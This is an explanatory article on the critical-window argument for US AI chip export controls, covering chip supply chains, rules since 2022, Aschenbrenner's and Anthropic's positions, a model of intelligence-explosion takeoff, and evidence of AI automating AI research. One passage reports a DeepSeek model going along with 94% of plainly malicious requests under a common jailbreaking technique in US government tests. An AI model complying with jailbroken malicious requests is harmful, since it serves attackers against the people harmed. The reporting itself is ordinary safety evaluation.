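# The critical-window argument for chip export controls during an intelligence explosion

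## What do chip export controls restrict, and what is an intelligence explosion?

Chip export controls are United States rules that require a licence to sell or provide advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Specialised AI chips supply most of the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapidly accelerating AI progress, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems then do the same again, faster. Supporters of the critical-window argument hold that the controls are worthwhile if they keep American compute well ahead of China's for the few years around such an explosion, even if they also push China to build its own chips later.

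### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce each word of output, a computer multiplies the input by these weights in billions of separate calculations, nearly all of which can run at the same time. An ordinary processor does only a few calculations at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands, which is why GPUs, first built for video games, became the standard AI chips. An AI chip also needs to fetch weights quickly, so it has stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. And because training a large model takes many chips, each one has to exchange results quickly with neighbouring chips.

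Training sets the model's weights. The computer shows the model a huge amount of text, compares its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. One American rule of January 2025 set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 training operations. Nvidia's H200, a chip that comes up throughout this dispute, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At that speed, one H200 would take about 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand would take about four months.

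Running a finished model takes little compute per answer but a great deal in total, especially when a company sets thousands of copies to work on long tasks. The third use is research experiments. Nobody knows in advance whether a new training method will work, so researchers try it on small models, then on larger ones, and most ideas fail. If AI systems took over the thinking in AI research, those trials would still need chips. Goldstein reports in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concluded in June 2026 that the supply of compute alone would in that case set the pace of progress. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that have less compute, so it has a commercial interest in how governments interpret that claim.

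It is also a strong claim. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) puts more weight on software, noting that better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware and that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. Both points are true, but researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so a chip shortage also slows the software progress that could compensate for it.

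Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, a California company, designs the leading ones but owns no factories. AMD and others design competing chips. TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, an island that Beijing claims as its own. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Japanese and American firms supply much of the remaining equipment.

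The foreign direct product rule lets the US government restrict chips made by a Taiwanese company. It extends American export law to products made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The government applied the rule to chips for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and later widened it to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment generally.

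### The controls since 2022

The present controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces them, restricted both high-end chips and the equipment to make them. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS cited China's weapons programmes, military decision-making and surveillance as reasons for the controls. The announcement did not discuss AI that builds AI. In Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), the historian Chris Miller traces the decision to a belief inside the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive AI progress. That belief is closer to the critical-window argument, but still quite different from it.

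The first rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, just enough to fall outside the rules. DeepSeek used the H800. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by counting a chip's total processing performance (roughly, operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and its performance density, so slowing the link no longer exempted a chip. The same update required licences for firms headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still stands (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had less processing power but fast memory, which suited it more to running models than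 to training them.

On 15 January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. The United States and 18 partners would have been able to buy chips freely, most other countries would have faced limits on their total compute, and China, Russia and North Korea would have been refused by default. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before its start date, and it never took effect (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS announced then that it would not enforce the rule, which most accounts call the repeal, but it struck most of the rule from the regulations only in November 2026.

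Policy towards China then loosened. In the summer of 2025 the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 there in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, for 25%. The government collects the money as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States from Taiwan for a security review. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) treats the legality of this arrangement as open to doubt. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused nearly all such applications, but would now judge each on its merits. Sales require independent testing, and a seller may ship to China no more than half as many of a given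 chip as it ships to customers in the United States.

Nvidia had permission to sell H200s to China, but in late February a Commerce official told Congress that it had not sold any, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Beijing also had reason to delay, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that shipments had stopped, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter. It excluded Chinese data-centre revenue from its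 next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could also get compute without importing chips by renting it from data centres abroad, a practice known as remote access. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026) described the purpose as bringing rented compute into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying controlled chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to firms headquartered in China. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already above this threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires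 licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion, though it exempts qualifying American companies there. The rule is interim and open for comment until 19 January 2027, so the threshold may change.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. In *Beyond Chips*, the American Action Forum sees the order as a sign that export controls are spreading from hardware to AI systems.

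### Chips and chipmaking equipment

Controls on chips limit how much compute China can buy or rent now. Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can make itself in later years, because a new factory takes years to build and longer to run well. The critical-window argument is mostly about chips, though much of the debate over what happens after the window is about equipment.

The October 2022 rules targeted factories according to the chips they made. For logic chips, which do calculations, the rules covered the generation the industry calls 16 or 14 nanometres and anything finer. Memory chips had separate thresholds. Chinese-owned factories making chips that met these thresholds normally could not buy American tools, while those making older kinds of chip still could. American equipment sales to China therefore fell but did not stop. The Congressional Research Service puts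 direct exports at $6.8 billion in 2021 and $4.2 billion in 2024.

The United States also depends more on its allies when it restricts equipment. ASML is Dutch and several of the other most important equipment makers are Japanese, so American rules are effective only if the Dutch and Japanese governments adopt similar ones, which they have partly done. In April 2026, senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim and a House colleague introduced a bill that aims to tighten the American rules and bring the allies' rules up to the same level, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).

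A government can loosen one kind of control and keep the other. The H200 decision, for example, loosened controls on finished chips and left the equipment rules unchanged. In a case between these two, a Chinese company designs its own chip and pays a foreign factory to make it. Huawei obtained some of its Ascend AI chips from TSMC this way, through other design firms, and the November 2026 rule also narrows this route.

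### Automated research, timelines and takeoff speed

Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of designing and testing their successors. For example, a company might ask its best model for a better one, and the model would choose the experiments, write the code, run the trials and train the result with no human researcher involved. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a spectrum from the use of AI for coding and chip operations, which labs have done for years, to full automation, which is not yet possible but may be near. Goldstein cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI models wrote 80% of the company's code by mid-2026 and that a typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years before. These figures don't measure how well the models can decide which experiments are worth running.

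An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration in AI progress that might occur once AI builds better AI. Many sources call the process recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first generation of AI that AI builds takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. The sum 12 + 6 + 3 + ... never exceeds 24, so in theory every later generation arrives within two years. Real hardware would stop the halving long before that, but even a few halvings would speed up progress dramatically. If each improvement is instead harder to find than the last, by just enough to cancel the extra research speed, every generation takes twelve months. Progress is then steady, with no explosion, even though AI does all the work.

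Timelines are estimates of when automated AI research or comparably powerful AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2028 has shorter timelines than someone who expects it in 2045. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from automating its own research to far exceeding human ability. One year would be a fast takeoff, and fifteen years a slow one. Either can vary without the other, so automated research could come soon and change things gradually, or come late and change them in months.

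People on both sides conflate timelines and takeoff speed, usually by asking whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is "imminent". For example, the February 2026 Brookings commentary bases the case for strict controls on imminence, finds that AI progress has hit a wall, and concludes that looser controls make sense. Progress has since continued. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from release because of its skill at breaking into computers; it had found more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities. Even a real plateau would mainly have been evidence about timelines. It would have postponed any critical window, but whether that window is decisive depends on takeoff speed. Rhodium Group frames the question better, asking whether full automation would give the front-runner a decisive lead or play out gradually.

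Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. A lab might put millions of questions to a competitor's model through its ordinary paid service and train its own model on the answers. Controls on hardware do not cover this because it involves no transfer of chips. A compute edge is the ratio by which one country's available AI compute exceeds another's. Rhodium Group estimates America's edge at several to one. Partly because of distillation, a compute edge need not produce an equally large gap between the two countries' models.

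Anthropic and many other supporters of tight controls argue that the United States has a short time to use its advantage in computing power, and that it could lose its lead if chips are sold or rented to China as automated AI research approaches. Opponents reply that the controls provoke China. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, argues that they hasten Chinese self-reliance. Other critics fear a military buildup, an AI race and a conflict over Taiwan. A different objection, made in the Brookings commentary, is that no decisive period is coming. If so, the United States would be giving up the world's largest chip market to protect a head start of no special value.

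## What is the critical-window argument, and who makes it?

The main statements of the critical-window argument come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. None of them sets it out step by step, but their texts together contain five premises and a conclusion:

1. Automated AI research, or AI of comparable power, will probably arrive within a few years.
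2. The supply of compute will largely determine which country gets there first and how fast it advances afterwards.
3. Export controls can keep China's compute far below America's during those years.
4. A lead in those years will bring the leader either a lasting advantage or time to make AI safe.
5. It is better for the United States and its allies to have that lead than for China to have it, or for neither side to have one.

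According to the critical-window argument, chip export controls are worthwhile even if they push China to replace foreign chips and chipmaking equipment with its own (substitution), because China will finish doing so too late to matter.

The conclusion depends on counting some years more heavily than others. Suppose the controls give the United States a large compute edge for the five years to 2031 but, by pushing China to build its own chip industry, cause it to lose a similar edge for the ten years after that. If an edge is worth the same in every year, this is a bad trade. If a year of edge around automated AI research is worth twenty ordinary years, it is an excellent trade, provided that automated research arrives before 2031. If it arrives in 2035, the United States will have given up its edge in the years when it matters most.

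The first four premises are forecasts, which evidence can support or undermine. The fifth is a value judgement, though the people who make it also give factual reasons. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read series of essays, Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and therefore trusts political systems in which people can experiment and correct mistakes. *2028* (2026), Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, argues that dictators have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. It adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, and when US government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model went along with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while American models did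 so for only 8%.

The safety figures describe labs' current practices, which could change quickly, and are weak evidence of what either government would do with a decisive lead. Someone could also accept all of these points and still prefer two roughly equal powers to one dominant power. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might abuse powerful AI, but he also lists democracies and AI companies. How much lost trade or added risk of conflict is "acceptable" for a lead is also a value judgement.

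### How the argument developed

In "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay from his 2024 series, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence would be militarily decisive. He compares it to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. With weapons some 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead is worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would create a gap like the one in the Gulf War. However, the coalition had already built its weapons, while a country with superintelligence would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build the weapons quickly. He also thinks a lead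 of months could be enough in a fast enough intelligence explosion, because superhuman hacking might disable an opponent's forces without new hardware.

He is much less sure that chip controls could secure such a lead. He calls them "incredibly prescient", but in 2024 he thought China could make good enough AI chips with the older manufacturing process it already had, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. He expected electricity to limit the largest training projects more than chips would, and China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He estimated that algorithms account for at least half of AI progress. American labs led in algorithms, but he thought China could easily steal their methods, so his most urgent recommendation was to secure the labs. He also has a financial interest in his forecasts. Transformer's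 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that shortly after making them he started a hedge fund, which now manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

Amodei made chips central to the argument in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released R1, its cheap rival to American models, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argues that R1 was roughly what one should have expected. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's underlying model came out about a year after the American ones, and he estimates that it was worse by an amount equivalent to halving the training cost. Together, these two factors mean that a cost eight times lower would have been on trend. Such savings also don't reduce the demand for chips,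 because companies spend them on training better models.

Amodei argues that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the result would be a "bipolar" world, in which he thinks China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, making the world "unipolar". He says they might then turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems, but that it is unclear whether a unipolar world would last.

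He defends the controls on the grounds that smuggling is hard to scale. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, some of them probably smuggled. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, he argues, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. So the controls could fail to stop DeepSeek and still keep China from getting millions of chips.

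The argument depends on how many chips it takes to train a model of a given capability, and by Amodei's own figures that number falls quickly. If training a certain model took two million chips in 2027 and the requirement fell fourfold each year, an equally good model would take 500,000 chips in 2028 and 125,000 in 2029, only two and a half times what DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. China would still need many more chips to run the model at scale, and the leading American models would be better by then. But the controls could delay a given level of AI in China by only a few years. To gain a lasting advantage, the United States would have to use those years to do something China could not later undo.

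Anthropic is more confident in its May 2026 paper. It expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, and the paper describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, the United States has tightened the controls and curbed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese labs are only a few months behind because they have distilled American models, rented chips abroad and bought American chips under looser rules. The American chips they buy meet part of China's own demand, so Huawei and Alibaba can fill data centres in poorer countries with Chinese chips. Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese customers from turning to Huawei, but in this scenario the sales help Huawei expand abroad.

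Amodei's essay of the previous year had hedged about a durable lead, but Anthropic now wrote without that hedge that a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. Its aim was also more ambitious. Anthropic put the American lead in May at "at least several months", so a lead of 12 to 24 months would mean widening the gap substantially, which is harder than preserving it. Among other things, the company wanted the government to restrict remote access, which BIS has since done in part with its November rule.

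Amodei's forecast has also moved later. In early 2025 he thought powerful AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that it was likely if existing trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which points to 2027 or 2028. That delay is small for a forecast of this kind, but repeated delays would weaken the argument, because each one moves the critical years closer to the time when China may have enough chips of its own.

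### The conditional and strong versions

In an early 2025 interview, the host of the newsletter ChinaTalk asked Amodei about Nvidia's objection that the less it sells in China, the more customers Huawei will have. Amodei replied that over 10 to 15 years this was "probably correct" and that China probably would catch up. But he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. He thought policy should target those years and called a horizon of 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant". A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wrote that China could be held back for a few years at most, because it would eventually build its own chips.

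This conditional version of the argument works only if powerful AI comes soon. Its premise is that targeted countries will find substitutes for the restricted chips, but too late to matter.

Anthropic goes further in its 2026 paper, writing that it sees little evidence that China's efforts to make its own chips will challenge American and allied leadership at all. It points out that Beijing's main chip programmes, including Made in China 2025 and a national investment fund, began years before the controls, and that despite this spending Chinese firms still lack extreme ultraviolet lithography and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. It also thinks the compute gap is widening, citing an analysis in which Huawei's output falls from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

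A supporter can hold both versions, but different evidence would refute each. If automated AI research is fifteen years away, the conditional version fails because China will have had time to catch up. The strong version can still hold, since on that view China would still be behind. If Chinese factories start producing competitive chips in large numbers in the early 2030s, the strong version fails, but the conditional version still holds as long as the critical years are over by then.

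In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, however, Amodei writes that he would refuse to sell chips to China even if powerful AI were much further off, because China is determined to build its own industry whatever the United States does, and sales would only help it in the meantime. He accepts that China will catch up eventually but denies that the controls bring the date forward. If he is right, China's shift to domestic chips is not a drawback of the controls, and they can be justified without a critical window. The window matters most to people who think the controls do speed up Chinese chipmaking and want to know whether they are still worthwhile.

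Anthropic also expects an ongoing contest rather than a race that one side wins for good. It sees four fronts: model quality, adoption at home, spread abroad, and political stability during the transition. It considers model quality the most important but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

This is hard to reconcile with a critical window. If the contest continues through the 2030s and 2040s, so does the need for compute, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2036 matters a great deal. Under the conditional version, that industry is unimportant only if the most important questions have been settled by then, which is close to saying that there is a finish line. The strong version avoids this problem because it includes the prediction that the United States will stay ahead in chips later too.

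The two ideas are compatible if a lead compounds, as it would in an intelligence explosion. The early years can then matter most, even in a contest that never formally ends. Investors who start early similarly stay ahead of later savers who earn the same return. But if followers can catch up easily, by distillation or by using published methods, an early lead fades.

"Window" has two meanings here. When Amodei spoke of a critical period, he meant the years in which an edge would be most valuable, which would end because AI had transformed the balance of power. Anthropic's "window of opportunity" is the time governments have left to secure a large lead before Chinese labs catch up through loopholes and distillation, and it could close because Congress is slow. The need to act quickly to secure a lead does not show that there will be a period in which that lead is especially valuable.

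### Winning and buying time

Supporters want a lead over China for two purposes. One is to gain enough military and economic power that China cannot threaten the United States or its allies. The other is to let American developers slow down and make their systems safe without China overtaking them.

The second purpose explains why people who worry about AI racing out of control also favour controls that hold back a rival. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei agreed with opponents of American AI regulation that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. Export controls seemed to him the best way to make room for safety work without losing the lead. American labs with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months ahead, whereas the same pause would leave them four months behind if their lead were only two months. Amodei thought two years was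 the largest lead the United States could achieve. Aschenbrenner independently gave almost the same numbers, writing that a healthy lead of perhaps two years would let the United States "cash in" parts of it, for example with a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

The two purposes conflict, because time spent on safety shortens the lead. If a few months of lead could be militarily decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, a government that wanted to win would be reluctant to allow a six-month pause. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, which is hard to reconcile with labs having used much of it to proceed cautiously. The company does argue that a close race would make labs cut corners and governments reluctant to regulate. Amodei (2026) has since gone further, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI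 capabilities.

A lead over China also gives no extra time if American companies use it to race one another. Amodei recognises this and expects democracies to deal with it through regulation, because one law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while no authority can bind both the United States and China. To provide that time, export controls therefore need an accompanying domestic law. Without one, they might lengthen the American lead but leave developers no more careful than before.

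Both men also see a lead as a basis for negotiation. Once it was clear that the United States would win, Aschenbrenner would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the plan was to start from strength and work towards some form of international governance, not to crush adversaries, which he doubted would work anyway. For example, he would let Chinese customers rent American models to develop drugs but block military uses. Chinese leaders would have to trust that a country with such an advantage would keep these promises.

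### The assumptions Washington came to share

In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (Programmable Mutter, August 2025), Henry Farrell, a political scientist critical of the policy, describes how similar ideas took hold in Washington. He calls them the "New Washington Consensus" and reduces them to four claims: competition between the United States and China matters more than anything else; artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) is close; whoever reaches it first will probably win; and America's great advantage is its control over the chips needed to train powerful AI. He names Amodei and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, among the believers. He gives Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, most of the credit for spreading the ideas.

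This is an opponent's summary, based at first on informal conversations, but other reporting supports much of it. Graham Webster interviewed more than ten former officials and policy experts for WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* (2025). Some had AGI explicitly in mind when they planned the 2022 controls, and some believed that a powerful AI system might help build a better one and so compound a country's lead. Several of the planners had worked at the same think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. One of them, Tarun Chhabra, now leads national security policy at Anthropic. Transformer likewise reports that "short timelines", "fast takeoffs" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular ideas in policy circles after ChatGPT's release. It discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy,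 also funded the Georgetown centre.

Webster's interviews show that "consensus" is too strong a word. Other officials worried about dangers such as automated hacking and engineered pathogens. Some were not thinking about AI at all. They pointed to reports that a Chinese supercomputer used to develop hypersonic missiles ran on chips that a Chinese firm may have designed with American software. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose department wrote the rules, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described the controls as speed bumps. The administration knew that China might eventually build an independent chip industry and that the controls could encourage it to. Officials who went ahead anyway accepted something like the trade-off in the conditional version of the argument, though not all for the same reason.

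The Trump administration has been less committed to these ideas. According to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI a distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong", while David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined winning as having the world run on American technology.

In August 2025, Farrell thought the bet was already failing. He doubted that AGI was near. He noted that Schmidt, who a few months earlier had expected AI to match top scientists by the end of the decade, was now warning with Selina Xu that nobody knew when AGI would arrive. Anthropic's coding figures and the abilities of Mythos Preview have since weakened that part of his case. He also doubted that governments can control future technologies as well as national security thinkers suppose, and that doubt does not depend on how fast AI advances.

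Farrell suspects that the assumption that mattered most was AI self-improvement. If the first country to reach AGI can use it to build better AI and speed up every other science, losing its hold over China's chip supply later matters little. If AI does not improve itself in this way, the United States has given up leverage that might have lasted for decades in exchange for a lead that China can close.

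## Would a temporary compute edge become a lasting lead?

Most technological leads fade as rivals catch up. Whether an American lead in AI would outlast the compute edge behind it depends largely on how strongly each advance speeds up the next.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a lab has 100,000 AI chips and a model that can do a human researcher's job. Some of the chips run copies of this model, which propose changes to the training method and write the code to test them. The rest run the tests. Eventually one change halves the computation needed for an answer of a given quality. The lab can then run twice as many copies on the same chips, which speeds up the search for the next improvement without the lab buying more chips.

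Eth and Davidson argue in a 2025 analysis for the research organisation Forethought that software improvements on existing hardware might be enough for an intelligence explosion. This answers sceptics, who often object that AI could not build better chips fast enough. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add two slower feedback loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps to manufacture more of them. The software loop favours whoever already has the chips, but China's industrial capacity would count for more in the other two, which depend on factories and power stations.

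Two effects slow the loop. Extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so twice the effort produces less than twice the progress. Ideas also get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated web text from training data, an easy gain that labs can make only once.

### A simple model

Let C be a lab's compute and S its software efficiency, meaning the amount of research work it gets from each unit of compute. Its total research effort is then C × S. In a standard model of research, closely related to Tadepalli's, software efficiency grows at a proportional rate of

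k · C^λ · S^(λ−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra effort pays off. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort gives only twice the progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better software has two opposite effects here. It adds research effort, hence the λ in the exponent of S, and it uses up easy ideas, hence the −β.

On a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1, because the first effect is then larger, and slows if λ/β is below 1. A given increase in compute multiplies the growth rate by the same factor at every level of software, so if a lab's compute C stays constant, the time it needs to get from one level to another is proportional to C^(−λ).

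In this illustrative example, an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese lab, both start automated research on the same day with the same software, and λ is 0.5. Ten to the power of 0.5 is about 3.2, so the Chinese lab takes about 3.2 times as long to reach any given software level. The table compares a takeoff in which the American lab improves its software a thousandfold in twelve months with one in which it does so in one month. The last row also assumes that β is 0.4, so that progress accelerates.

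| | Twelve-month takeoff | One-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| American lab reaches the level after | 12 months | 1 month |
| Chinese lab reaches it after | 38 months | 3.2 months |
| American lead | 26 months | about 2 months |
| Ratio of American to Chinese software efficiency one month after the start | 1.3 | 180 |

A faster takeoff therefore shortens the lead in calendar time but widens the capability gap on any given date while the takeoff lasts. A compute edge could be overwhelming in a fast takeoff and still give a lead of only a few weeks, so people who emphasize the size of the gap and people who emphasize how briefly it lasts could both be right, but they would still disagree about what a government can do in that time.

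If the Chinese lab obtains equal compute at month 12 of the slower takeoff, it will by then have made as much progress as the American lab made in its first 3.8 months. It will be about eight months behind, and with equal compute it will stay eight months behind. The resulting gap in ability keeps growing if λ/β is above 1, but if λ/β is below 1, the gap shrinks until the lead hardly matters. In this model, the advantage from a temporary edge lasts only as long as progress keeps accelerating. Software on a given stock of chips presumably has some limit, which the follower would reach eight months after the leader.

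The lead also depends heavily on the inputs. With a fourfold edge, which is closer to Rhodium Group's "several to one", the twelve-month takeoff gives a lead of 12 months instead of 26. A tenfold edge with a λ of 0.3 also gives a lead of about 12 months.

### The estimates, and the dispute over experiments

Researchers estimate λ/β by counting how many times software efficiency has doubled for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill.

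| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, but only one range, Eth and Davidson's 1 to 4, excludes values below 1.

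These data give only the ratio of λ to β, but the length of the lead in the example above depends on λ alone. Economists therefore have a rough idea of whether automated research would accelerate but a much poorer one of how many months of lead a given compute edge would produce, and supporters of the critical-window argument need to know both.

Tadepalli also separates two things that the simple model combines. One is efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do. The other is capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Efficiency can't substitute for capability, just as no number of first-year students can replace one great researcher. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. In Tadepalli's central estimates, capability clears the threshold easily, at 3.45, while efficiency barely does, at 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the inputs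 at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, and published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten.

Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers and leaves out the compute for their experiments, which could be the tightest constraint. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat research as a combination of thinking and experiment compute, and study how easily one can replace the other. If better thinking lets researchers run fewer experiments, the feedback loop in software progress can keep accelerating. But if every idea needs a test of a certain size, even a million automated researchers will have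 to wait for the same chips. Tadepalli reports that estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, so past data have not settled the question.

A compute bottleneck supports the premise that chips set the pace, but undermines the premise that an early lead lasts. In the extreme case where experiments are the only constraint, better software no longer adds research effort. The growth rate becomes k · C^λ · S^(−β), which always falls as S rises, so there is no explosion. But the time to reach a given level is still proportional to C^(−λ), so a rival with a tenth of the compute still takes 3.2 times as long. Critics who cite the bottleneck against an intelligence explosion, and supporters who cite it in favour of chip controls, each rely on only one of these implications.

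The intermediate case is also less favourable to an explosion than the table suggests. If thinking and experiments matter equally, and better software adds only to the thinking, progress accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2, which none of the central values does. This threshold may be too high, since more efficient software can also reduce the compute that experiments need.

### Has the loop begun?

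AI already does a large share of the work in AI research, but it is harder to tell how much faster models improve as a result.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains the fullest account from inside a company. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code has, so the change between models is more informative than any single figure.

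In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

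AI models are still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude models to suggest a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic argues that this weakness matters less than it seems because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

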